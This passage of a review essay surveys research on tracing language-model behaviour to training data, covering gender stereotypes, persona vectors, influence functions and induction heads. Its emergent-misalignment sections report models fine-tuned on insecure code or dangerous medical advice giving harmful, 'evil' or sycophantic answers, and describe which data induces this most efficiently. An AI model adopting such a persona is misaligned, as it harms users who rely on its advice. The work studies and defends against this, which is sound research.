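Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, changed the text from the start of training instead. They used a small model similar to BERT and a corpus of about 100 million words, in which male terms made up 2.07% of the text and female terms 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender flipped, which balanced the genders and made the corpus 59% larger. The model trained on this corpus showed clearly less bias on a score combining CrowS-Pairs and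 StereoSet, a similar test. When they added the same number of random duplicate sentences instead, bias fell only slightly.

The random duplicates are an important control because better language models also tend to score as more biased. Across 16 standard models, Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between language performance and measured bias, so any change that harms performance could make a model look less biased. The duplicates harmed performance about as much as the flipped copies did, so poorer performance cannot explain most of the effect. But the combined bias score covers race and religion as well as gender, so it doesn't measure how much the model's gender associations with particular occupations changed.

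### Comparing the corpus with the output

Most researchers cannot afford to retrain a large model, so they compare its output with its corpus. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares the output of Olmo 7B, an early Olmo model, with its pre-training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers retrieved 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and classified the continuations by their gendered words.

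The share of women in the model's texts correlated strongly with the share of female words in the corpus, for every type of prompt and every sampling method. This supports the loose version of the explanation. The strict version has weaker support, because the share of women was on average 8.52 percentage points lower in the model's texts than in the corpus. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the imbalance in its data.

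Some of that gap may come from how they counted. They counted individual words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, discarding any text that contained both male and female words. Suppose every text had two gendered words, each with an independent 40% chance of being female. Then 16% of the texts would be all female and 36% all male, so 31% of the remaining texts would be female. Real texts tend to stay with one person, which makes the distortion smaller, but a model that copied its corpus exactly could still appear to amplify its gender imbalance. The corpus counts are also rough, because "She called the plumber" counts as evidence for a female plumber.

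### When stereotypes appear

If stereotypes come from simple word patterns, they should appear early in training, when a model is learning which words go together. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 780 checkpoints from several model families in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. In Olmo 2 1B, stereotyping rose most sharply in the first 130,000 of about 1.9 million pre-training steps (6.82%). The model's overall CrowS-Pairs score was 46.1% before training, 58.1% at step 130,000 and 59.7% at the end of pre-training.

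The change in gender stereotypes was smaller. Before training, when its parameters were random, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 182 of the 320 gender pairs (56.9%). It had not yet learned anything about gender, so this preference must come from incidental differences between the sentences, such as their length. A model with no gender stereotypes may therefore score some way above 50% on this test. By the end of pre-training on four trillion tokens, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 207 pairs (64.7%). After the first 130,000 steps, the score had varied between 60.6% and 65.3% with no clear trend.

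Yahia and colleagues also tested whether the model learned the stereotypes that its corpus supports. They measured how strongly two words go together with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{N\,(n_{uv}+1)}{(n_u+1)(n_v+1)}.$$

N is the number of words in the corpus sample, and n_u and n_v are the counts of the words u and v. The joint count n_uv is the number of occurrences of u with v within 40 words on either side. The PMI difference for each test pair is the PMI of the stereotypical wording minus that of the counter-stereotypical wording.

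For example, take the sentences "The nurse said she was tired" and "The nurse said he was tired", and suppose that a corpus of 10 million words has these counts:

| | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the pronoun | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Occurrences of "nurse" with the pronoun nearby (out of 1,000) | 250 | 500 |
| PMI with "nurse" | 6.97 | 5.97 |

The PMI for "she" is log₂(250 × 10,000,000 / (1,000 × 20,000)), or log₂ 125, ignoring the added ones, which hardly change the result. The two columns differ by 1, so "she" appears near "nurse" twice as often as "he" does, relative to how common each pronoun is. In raw counts, however, "he" appears near "nurse" twice as often as "she". A model that copied the raw counts would make most nurses men, while a model that learned the relative association would link "nurse" with women. The claim that stereotypes mirror word counts is therefore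 incomplete without stating whether the counts are raw or relative.

The researchers ranked the test pairs by this difference and compared the ranking with each model's preferences, after adjusting both for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant for both Olmo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The models also became better at predicting text over the same period, so bias and ability could have risen together for many reasons. The comparison between pairs shows more specifically that each model acquired more of the stereotypes that its corpus supported.

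A correlation of this kind cannot show which sentences produced a stereotype in the model. Text in which "nurse" appears near "she" also tends to contain women's first names and words such as "caregiver", and any of these could produce the same association. Replacing only the "she" near "nurse" might well leave the stereotype in place, much as removing the gender direction from word embeddings did.

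### The shift towards women after pre-training

The explanation is harder to apply to post-training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model and the model after each of fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They asked each version for short life stories about people in 15 occupations, without stating the person's gender, and collected 9,600 stories. Another language model labelled the gender of each main character. Its labels were right for 90.5% of stories where the prompt had stated the gender.

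Each post-trained version was more likely than the base model to make the character a woman. The table gives each version's odds ratio, which is its odds of producing a female character divided by the base model's odds. The last two columns convert these ratios into probabilities for two hypothetical occupations.

| Version | Odds ratio | 95% interval | If the base model wrote 10% women | If the base model wrote 50% women |
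|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 20% | 70% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 24% | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 26% | 76% |

Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause of the shift in the fine-tuning data, about 2.1 million instructions with answers. The data contain 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7%. That surplus would multiply the odds of a female word by about 1.08, far less than 2.31. Most of the 15 occupations also appeared mainly with male associations, which should have shifted the model toward male words. They conclude that neither count explains the shift.

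The audit rules out these two counts but doesn't test a more relevant one. The researchers used only the users' instructions to label the gender of each mention of an occupation. Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the answers, so the most important count is how often an answer introduces a woman when the instruction doesn't specify a gender. A few thousand stories about female scientists could have more effect on this task than millions of pronouns in other contexts. The total word count includes the answers, but it mixes such stories with everything else, including mentions of kings and lords and the verb "miss".

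The size of the first jump is also uncertain because the base model had a different prompt. It had to continue a first-person description that ended with words such as "The carpenter is", while the later versions all had the same prompt, an instruction to write a story. Comparing the later versions with each other is therefore fairer, but their intervals overlap so much that the steady rise from 2.31 to 3.14 could be partly chance.

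The Olmo 3 base model doesn't fit the simple explanation either. In nearly all of 84 candidate occupations, it portrayed a larger share of workers as women than the share in the United States workforce, whereas the older Olmo 7B portrayed too few as women. This may be because the two models were trained on different corpora and given different prompts, and Olmo 3's prompt explicitly listed gender as a detail to fill in. Olmo 3's developers also included instructions and worked reasoning in the base model's training data. If chat models wrote some of that text, the base model could have learned their tendencies before post-training began. Gadhia and colleagues audited only the fine-tuning data, so this last explanation remains a guess.

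The occupations kept roughly their stereotypical order. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. These figures combine all four versions of the model, so they cannot show whether the gap narrowed during post-training. Within each version, though, the heavily male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters. Carpenters and mechanics were still mostly men, even though more women appeared in the stories overall.

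Thaler and colleagues saw much the same in the post-trained versions of Olmo 7B. After fine-tuning, the share of women was 10.53 percentage points above the share of female words in the pre-training corpus. After preference training as well, it was 27.12 points above. Here too, the base model was given different prompts from the post-trained versions. By their count, the fine-tuning data were more balanced than the pre-training corpus but still 61% male.

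Their analysis of the preference data suggests that it is better to compare word counts between the preferred and rejected answers. Both contained more male words than female ones, but the imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8% against 20.4%). Because preference training depends on the difference between the two answers, it can move a model towards women even when both contain more male words. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by balancing the pairs and repeating the training.

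Word counts explain another of Gadhia and colleagues' findings even less well. When the prompt stated the character's gender, fine-tuning made stories about men much more varied in content (by 0.99 standard deviations) but stories about women only a little more varied (by 0.27). When the model chose the gender itself, this disadvantage for women disappeared. It is hard to see how counts of male and female words could predict this pattern. A later section describes other habits that appear in post-training without an evident source.

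Yahia and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-training hardly changed stereotypes. Olmo 2 1B's overall CrowS-Pairs score was 59.7% both at the end of pre-training and after all the post-training. They also disrupted a word such as "girl" with noise, then restored the original activation at one position and measured how much of the stereotyped preference returned. Activations from the post-trained model restored the base model's preference about as well as the base model's own did, and the base model's activations worked about as well in the post-trained model.

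These results conflict less than they appear to, because CrowS-Pairs mostly measures which of two wordings a model associates with a group, while the story test measures how often the model makes a character female when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Post-training could raise the overall share of women without changing the relative associations. Pre-training text would then account for how occupations rank by their share of women, and post-training for much of the overall lean towards female characters. The studies used different models, so confirming this would require running both tests on the same model.

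### Counts for single words

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, tested the strict version word by word in systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. In Italian, "I have become a student" requires a gendered verb form, "diventata" for a female speaker and "diventato" for a male one, but the English words don't indicate the speaker's gender. For each such word, the researchers compared the form the system produced with the form more common in its training data.

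A system that followed the counts would always choose the more common form. But when Conti and colleagues' main model produced a feminine form, it was usually the rarer one (87.8% of the time in Spanish, 85.5% in French and 92.1% in Italian). They conclude that the model had learned that masculine forms are more common in general, rather than learning a separate proportion for each word.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The masculine form was more common for about nine in ten of the words, so the feminine form would usually be the rarer one regardless of what the model had learned. The published counts allow a fairer comparison. Across the three languages, the model chose the feminine form in 42% of the 1,043 cases where the masculine form was more common, and in 53% of the 109 cases where the feminine form was more common. The counts for individual words may therefore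 have had a small effect on the model's choices.

The system could also use the speaker's voice, and it chose correctly for 77% to 81% of the feminine terms. When the researchers removed the information from the audio, the part of the system that writes the translation strongly favoured masculine forms. So the training data seem to have set a default, which the input could override. The same may happen in a chat model, where a request for a "specific person" might trigger a different default from an unfinished sentence about a plumber.

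### Seeds, data recipes and disagreeing tests

Even a large difference between two models may not be caused by the data a researcher changed. Yahia and colleagues compared ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. On CrowS-Pairs, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, while the score for gender varied less, from 56.9% to 61.3%.

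Much of this contrast is due to the size of the tests. CrowS-Pairs has 72 pairs about appearance and 320 about gender, and the highest- and lowest-scoring models were 14 pairs apart on both. Still, a researcher who trained one model with a suspected source and one without it could easily find a four-point difference in gender bias caused only by the random seed. Scores for single occupations may be even less stable, as Tang and Jiang found with BERT.

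Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models of about a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different data recipe. Five of the recipes mixed two large corpora, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 1.7, in different proportions. The table shows the overall scores across all types of stereotype.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs (%) | StereoSet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.17 | 60.97 |
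| A quarter | 57.66 | 61.82 |
| Half | 58.56 | 61.40 |
| Three quarters | 58.62 | 63.49 |
| All | 59.15 | 61.92 |

On StereoSet, the bias score rises, falls, rises and falls again as the share of DCLM-Baseline grows, and the model trained on three-quarters DCLM-Baseline is more biased than the models trained on either corpus alone. Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects of mixing data are not monotonic. On CrowS-Pairs, however, bias in the same five models rises steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline. Each score has a margin of error of more than two points and comes from a single seed, so the ups and downs on StereoSet may be noise. Without more runs, there is little reason to trust either pattern.

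Removing Reddit from Dolma 1.7 had similarly mixed effects. The gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, as one would expect if Reddit were a source of gender stereotypes. But the race score rose on one test and fell on the other. Both overall scores changed by less than a point, so most of these shifts were not visible in them.

Another result suggests how much of this could be chance. Each of the four removals from Dolma 1.7 raised the appearance score on CrowS-Pairs, even though one of them removed only computer code. Code contains very little about people's looks, so the baseline model, trained on all of Dolma 1.7, more likely happened to have a low score. The effect of filtering for quality was no more predictable. Keeping only the documents that a quality classifier ranked in the top tenth raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for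 another.

Some tests can miss bias. BBQ, which asks multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, gave near-zero bias scores for small Olmo 2 models that were clearly biased on the other tests. The models strongly preferred certain answer letters, whatever the question. Because the stereotyped answers were spread evenly across the letters, this preference cancelled out any bias in the scores.

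With enough seeds and a reliable test, removing a source such as Reddit can show whether the source matters in a given training recipe, but not what in it matters, because Reddit differs from the other text in topics, slang and tone as well as pronouns. The experiment also kept the total amount of training the same, so it measured the effect of replacing Reddit with more of everything else.

Changing pronouns can isolate the contribution of single words much better, and a more selective version of the Pythia experiment could test the strict explanation. Researchers would choose half of the occupations at random and replace the pronouns only in sentences that mention those occupations, from the start of training and with several seeds. If the model learns a separate proportion for each occupation, its stereotypes should change only for that half. If it learns a general lean and a rough grouping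 of jobs, its stereotypes about the other occupations should change too. For example, it might associate nurses more with men because of altered sentences about receptionists.

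## Character traits and image concepts: attributing an internal direction

Retraining a model on altered pronouns shows how its answers change, but an answer reflects many concepts at once. Researchers have therefore also tried to trace a concept's representation inside the model to the training data. They measure the data's influence on a probe's prediction, or on the model's activations along a direction, rather than on the probability of an answer.

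### Snakes in an image classifier

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues made an early attempt with images in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023). They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The two concepts they chose were snakes, which cover 17 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and a visual pattern in which a finely detailed area meets a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on the activations at a chosen layer. They then used TRAK to score every training image by its importance for the probe's predictions. TRAK is a relative of influence functions that compresses the gradients and combines estimates from several trained models (here 20).

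The top-ranked images looked sensible. For the snake concept, they showed whole snakes at deeper layers and snake-like textures at an earlier one. The ranking also depended on the probe. When Konz and colleagues limited the probe to a few entries of the activation, almost all the highest- and lowest-ranked images had a honeycomb texture.

They then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 top-ranked images, retrained the classifiers each time and fitted new probes. Even after they removed 10,000 images, roughly 8% of the training set, the probes detected both concepts as accurately as before. Konz and colleagues conclude that a network learns a concept from a broad range of examples and does not depend on a few special ones. Most examples of a concept also had similar scores, which supports this conclusion. This is what one would expect if the sources are redundant, like the thousand interchangeable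 knock-knock jokes.

Another explanation is that the network gave the probes enough information to pick out snakes without ever learning to treat snakes as a group. The training set had only about 2,200 snake photographs, so removing 10,000 images could have taken out most of them. But the new probes were still trained on the original snake photographs, and the network may have learned about scales, curves and foliage from other categories. The experiment therefore shows that the information survived, but not that the network's own concept did. For the other pattern, the test set had only 20 images, so a small loss of accuracy would not have shown up.

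It might seem better to compare the direction itself before and after retraining. Konz and colleagues explain why this can mislead. Two training runs may arrive at the same representation in different coordinates. If a rotation U turns one network's activations h and direction φ into the other's, then

$$(U\varphi)^\top (Uh) = \varphi^\top U^\top U h = \varphi^\top h,$$

so the two probes agree on every image although their directions may look unrelated. After retraining from scratch, researchers have to rebuild the direction in the new network or measure its behaviour instead.

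"The source of a direction" is also ambiguous, as Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) found with gorillas in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*. They fitted a probe for sex to a model that recognises individual animals. The model does use this direction, since steering along it made 24% of the test images match a gorilla of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4% for random directions. Because the probe's weights are a weighted sum of training activations, they could list the images that make up the direction. Blackbacks, maturing males that are hard to tell from females, were four times as common on that list as in the training data.

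But leaving out any one gorilla and refitting the probe changed its AUROC by at most 0.016, and leaving out some of the prominent animals improved it, so an example can make up much of a direction without being necessary for it. Nolting and colleagues also refitted only the probe and did not retrain the underlying model. That model could already separate the sexes about as well before it was fine-tuned on gorillas, so the concept did not originate in the gorilla photographs.

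### From one output to one concept

An experiment with an image generator shows why whole outputs make poor queries. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, trained a generator on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, then had it draw a red triangle, a combination it had never seen. Two existing attribution methods traced the picture only to training images of triangles, never to red ones. Concept-TRAK instead measures how the generator's output changes when the chosen concept is added to the prompt. It then traces that change to training images. When the researchers asked about colour, 90% of the top ten images were red, and when they asked about shape, 80% were triangles.

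This tests resemblance, because Park and colleagues counted an image as correct if it contained the concept and did not retrain the generator without that image. A search for the label "red" would have scored 100%. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, the older methods also had no input specifying the concept to look for.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) made a similar change for language models. In one example, a model answered a question about revenge with a violent response that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. An ordinary influence function traced the response to clusters of training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers instead used a direction for "evil" as the measured quantity, the top clusters were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

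Let h(x, θ) be the activation at a chosen layer while the model processes a test text x, and let φ be the direction. The measured quantity is f(θ) = φ⊤h(x, θ). Putting it into the influence function gives

$$\mathcal{I}_\varphi(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta\!\left(\varphi^\top h(x,\theta^*)\right)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive score predicts that giving the training example z more weight would move the activation on x further along φ. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their general formula but omit it from this one, so taking both formulas literally would reverse the ranking. Keeping the minus sign throughout gives the right sign both here and for the scores that take less compute.

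### Two cheaper scores

Concept Influence needs a gradient for every training example and an approximation of the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show how it relates to two simpler scores that need neither. Let J_x be the table of derivatives of the activation on x with respect to the parameters, J_z the same table for z, and g_z the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activation. For the parameters that affect this layer, the chain rule gives

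$$\nabla_\theta\!\left(\varphi^\top h(x)\right) = J_x^\top \varphi, \qquad \nabla_\theta L(z) = J_z^\top g_z.$$

Four simplifications follow.

1. *Set the curvature to the identity.* With H = I, the score becomes −φ⊤M g_z, where M = J_x J_z⊤. This cross-input matrix describes how a training step on z carries over to the activation on x.
2. *Set the cross-input matrix to the identity.* With M = I, the score is −φ⊤g_z. The test text x has dropped out, because the formula now assumes that training on z changes the activation on every text in the same way.
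3. *Replace the gradient with a difference in activations.* The vector −g_z is the direction in which the activation on z would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Suppose z consists of a prompt p and an answer y, and the model's own answer to p is y′. Kowal and colleagues assume that −g_z is roughly proportional to the difference between the activations on the two answers. The score becomes φ⊤[h(p, y) − h(p, y′)], which is called Projection Difference.
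4. *Ignore the model's own answer.* This leaves φ⊤h(p, y), or Vector Filter, which simply measures how strongly the training answer expresses the concept.

The paper calls the results first-order approximations, but the derivation doesn't fully support that description. The third step relies on a plausible but unproven analogy between a gradient and a difference. The fourth step discards what the model would have written anyway, so an example can score highly even if the model would learn nothing from it.

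A simple case with two-entry activations and invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Let φ = (0.6, 0.8) be a direction for evil. The first of two training examples gives dangerous health advice where the model would have given sound advice. The second is a villain's speech, written on request, much like the one the model would have written.

| | Health advice | Villain's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the training answer | (3, 4) | (5, 5) |
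| Activation on the model's own answer | (1, 0.5) | (5, 4) |
| Vector Filter | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Projection Difference | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Vector Filter ranks the speech first, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Projection Difference subtracts 6.2 for the model's own speech, leaving 0.8, and ranks the health advice first. Suppose the test text is about ruling the world, and training on the speech has its full effect there (M = I) but training on the health advice has only a tenth of its effect (M = 0.1 I). If −g_z equals the difference in activations, restoring M gives 0.4 for the health advice and 0.8 for the speech, so the speech ranks first again.

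Projection Difference, the method for screening fine-tuning data discussed earlier in connection with humour, comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors. These are directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). To build one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and have a second model score the responses. They then subtract the average activation for responses that suppress the trait from the average for those that show it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this procedure to 240 traits, such as "speculative" and "acerbic".

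Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples. Vector Filter took 57 seconds. Projection Difference took 142 seconds because the model has to write its own answer to each prompt. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time to approximate the inverse Hessian. Vector Filter and Projection Difference also need only the original model, so a developer can run them before fine-tuning.

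### Emergent misalignment

To test whether the rankings were faithful, Kowal and colleagues needed a trait that a small amount of fine-tuning could produce. They used emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as code with security holes, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Harmless versions of the same datasets do not have a comparable effect, so extra training alone doesn't explain this. The flawed code alone doesn't explain it either, because models did not become broadly misaligned when the prompts said the insecure code was for teaching. One explanation is that the flawed examples strengthen a harmful persona the model had already learned in pre-training, because such a persona predicts the flawed answers well.

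Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems. One medical answer advised a diabetic to skip every third dose of insulin. Only half of each dataset was flawed, and the rest was ordinary. A judge model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to unrelated questions for evil and sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then ranked the training examples by each method, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and fine-tuned again.

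Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Training only on the top 10–20% often produced a more evil model than training on everything. For insecure code, the *Concept Influence* summary on the website of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, gives evil scores of roughly 1% with the full dataset and 10% with the selected subset. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions for both traits, but for sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did better than Concept Influence on the opinions and the medical advice.

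The low-compute scores did well when the training examples resembled the test questions, as harmful opinions and medical advice do. They were much less reliable on the maths mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes found none of the flawed examples. A wrong sum has no evil content, so its activation may not point along the evil direction, even if training on many wrong sums eventually makes the model worse. The cross-input matrix and the curvature capture that link, but the low-compute scores leave them out.

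### When every example is bad

The half-flawed datasets are a fairly easy test, because a method can succeed by separating flawed examples from ordinary ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked this with WildGuard, a safety classifier that uses no information about the model being trained. On a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.9998, against 0.917 for influence scores). The paper describes filtering by WildGuard's scores as equally effective in one sentence and less effective in another. Either way, methods that appear to perform attribution on such a mixture could largely be detecting harmful text. Kowal and colleagues did not include a classifier of this kind among the four methods they compared.

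Paulo and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments on datasets that contained only bad advice, about cars, careers or education. For each of 44 test questions, they took ten answers from the misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its judge score was from the average for that question, rather than using an internal direction. This weighting largely cancels out features that good and bad answers share, such as being in English. Sindlinger and colleagues used an influence contrast between paired sentences to study grammar, and this method extends it to sets of graded answers.

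The table shows how often Olmo 3 7B gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad career advice. The researchers trained 12 models for each filtered dataset, varying the starting values and data order.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | about 45% |
| A random 20% removed | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |
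| The 20% WildGuard rates most harmful removed | about 45% |
| The 20% WildGuard rates least harmful removed | about 47% |

This is better evidence of faithfulness than the mixed datasets provide, because the scores predicted differences among examples that were all harmful. When the researchers split the data into tenths by predicted influence and trained on one tenth at a time, misalignment generally rose with predicted influence, including in the middle of the ranking.

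The sources were still highly redundant, and no small group of examples was solely responsible for the misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the dataset, about 300 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset did. Even the least influential 5% gave a misalignment rate of about 20%, whereas the original model's answers were aligned more than 95% of the time. The influence scores identify examples that teach the behaviour more efficiently, though Paulo and colleagues could not say what makes those examples special. Influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples for these qualities worked less well than using the scores.

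The rankings also differed between models. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75–0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3–0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than filtering with Olmo's own. Which examples cause misalignment therefore depends partly on the model.

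Given these results, some of Concept Influence's advantage may come from the contrast built into a persona vector, which is a difference between two averages. The method it was compared with in the study by Kowal and colleagues measured influence on the most evil answers alone, with no good answers for comparison. An influence function with graded answers might have performed as well, but nobody appears to have compared it directly with Concept Influence.

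### Several directions called "evil"

The accuracy of an attribution is limited by how well the direction represents the trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built three evil vectors for the Olmo 3 base model, one from descriptions of an evil character called Alex, one from dialogues in which Alex speaks, and one from stories. Adding any of the three to the model's activations made its text more evil, by an average of about 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, but the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5. The choice of judge model mattered much less, since vectors made with two different judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93.

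The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. The vector from descriptions led more often to attacks on people who had challenged the character, while the one from dialogues led more often to harm in the name of an ideal and rarely to cruelty for pleasure. A developer who screens data with the dialogue vector might therefore miss sadistic examples. Steering tests do not reveal this problem because all three vectors pass them. Ranking the same fine-tuning data with each vector would be an easy way to check, but the study did not attribute any of the vectors to training data.

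A direction can also include something that is not part of the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter model for each of 24 traits. The direction for each trait was the average change in activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of directions had a positive cosine, largely because they shared a component that made up about half of each direction's length and reflected fine-tuning in general. Removing this component did not make traits with opposite behaviours point in opposite directions. Attribution with the unadjusted directions could give an example a high honesty score merely because it resembled fine-tuning data. Persona vectors from contrasting prompts should be less affected, since both prompts go to the same model.

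### From planted examples to ordinary training

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers had deliberately added the flawed examples to the data. Kowal and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter, the crudest method, did best here. When the model was trained on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest, it also reached 67 for instruction following, but its evil score was 0.8. All the evil scores are very low, however, and since the evil score rose with the amount of training data, part of the improvement may come from using a twentieth as much data.

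Other results on ordinary fine-tuning data have been less consistent. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used influence functions to find the examples that most affected whether four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected 2.5% of the data, or doubling its weight, had unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked reliably, and better than rewriting answers in random examples. The influence scores identified prompts where changing the answer would matter, but they did not predict the effect of removing the original examples. Tracing broader habits of chat models to training data has also been difficult, as a later section describes.

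*Probe based data attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a harmful behaviour that arose on its own during Olmo 2's preference training. The researchers ranked the preference pairs, either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the training. Paulo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that filtering the kind of data developers actually use can reduce misalignment.

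These studies all examine post-training, but the directions form much earlier, during pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built working persona vectors from Olmo 3 after only 0.22% of its pre-training, or about 13 billion tokens. The directions may have existed even earlier, but the method cannot find them until the model can write coherent text. Although the first vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, they could still steer the finished chat model. So when training on insecure code makes a model more evil, Concept Influence can identify the examples that strengthened an existing direction, but not the text that created it, because that text is not in the dataset it ranks.

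Because the evil vector appears early, testing its origin would take comparatively little compute. Researchers could repeat just the first 13 billion tokens of pre-training without, say, crime fiction or abusive forum posts, then rebuild the vector and see whether it still steers the model. Humour would be harder to test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built a vector for a joking, playful manner, but it barely affected Olmo 3 even at the end of pre-training. It worked better in Apertus, another open model. Both results concern a tendency to joke, so they don't show when a model learns to recognise a pun.

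## Attention heads, sparse features and corpus regions as units of attribution

A persona vector belongs to a whole layer of a model, and Concept Influence ranks single training examples. Researchers can also choose a much smaller part of the model, such as one attention head, or a much larger part of the corpus, such as all customer-support pages about literature. Both choices affect which text they identify as the source.

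### Heads that copy

An attention head is a component that, at each token, takes information from earlier tokens and adds it to the current activation. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced two kinds of head in small Pythia models. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more probable. In a letter that mentions Mrs Abernathy twice, it helps the model finish the surname the second time, even if the name never occurred in training. Previous-token heads record at each token which token came before it, and the induction head uses this information to find the right place to copy from.

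Chen and colleagues used an influence function with two changes. The measured quantity f is how strongly the head's own output favours the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, which keeps meaning out of the measurement. The gradients and the curvature cover only the head's own parameters, θ_h:

$$\mathcal{I}_h(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_h} f^\top\, \hat{H}_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z).$$

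This takes fairly little compute (384 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model), but it misses text that helps the head indirectly, for example by improving a previous-token head that feeds it.

To test the scores, the researchers trained models of 14 to 160 million parameters from scratch. They scored every training sample from the period when the heads form, roughly a million per model, and selected up to about a tenth of them. Ignoring the gradients of the selected samples delayed or weakened the heads, while inserting extra copies of the samples made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random samples made little difference.

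The most influential samples look like junk text and include XML settings files full of encoded strings, LaTeX, program code and the string "Aczg" repeated many times. Such samples make sense for a head that copies, but simple repetition doesn't fully explain their influence, because random samples matched for repeated token sequences, entropy and domain had a weaker effect. The researchers also had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top samples and write programs that generate new text from them. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score by 10–16% across the four model sizes, so the form of the text seems to matter more than its content.

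Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they call the selected samples necessary. Models trained without them eventually reached similar induction scores, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period. The attribution scores therefore identify text that speeds up the formation of the heads but that other text can replace.

The top tenth of samples still accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. A narrow mechanism such as copying may well have more concentrated sources than a social concept, though nobody appears to have compared the two with the same method. One page of repeated strings contains hundreds of examples of copying, compared with only a few in an ordinary paragraph. The text from which a model learns about gender and humour is much more scattered.

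Even for copying, a single head may be too small a unit of attribution. Samples selected for one induction head scored about ten times higher on other induction heads than on other kinds of heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head stopped behaving like an induction head. A researcher who measured only that head would have concluded that the model was losing the ability to copy.

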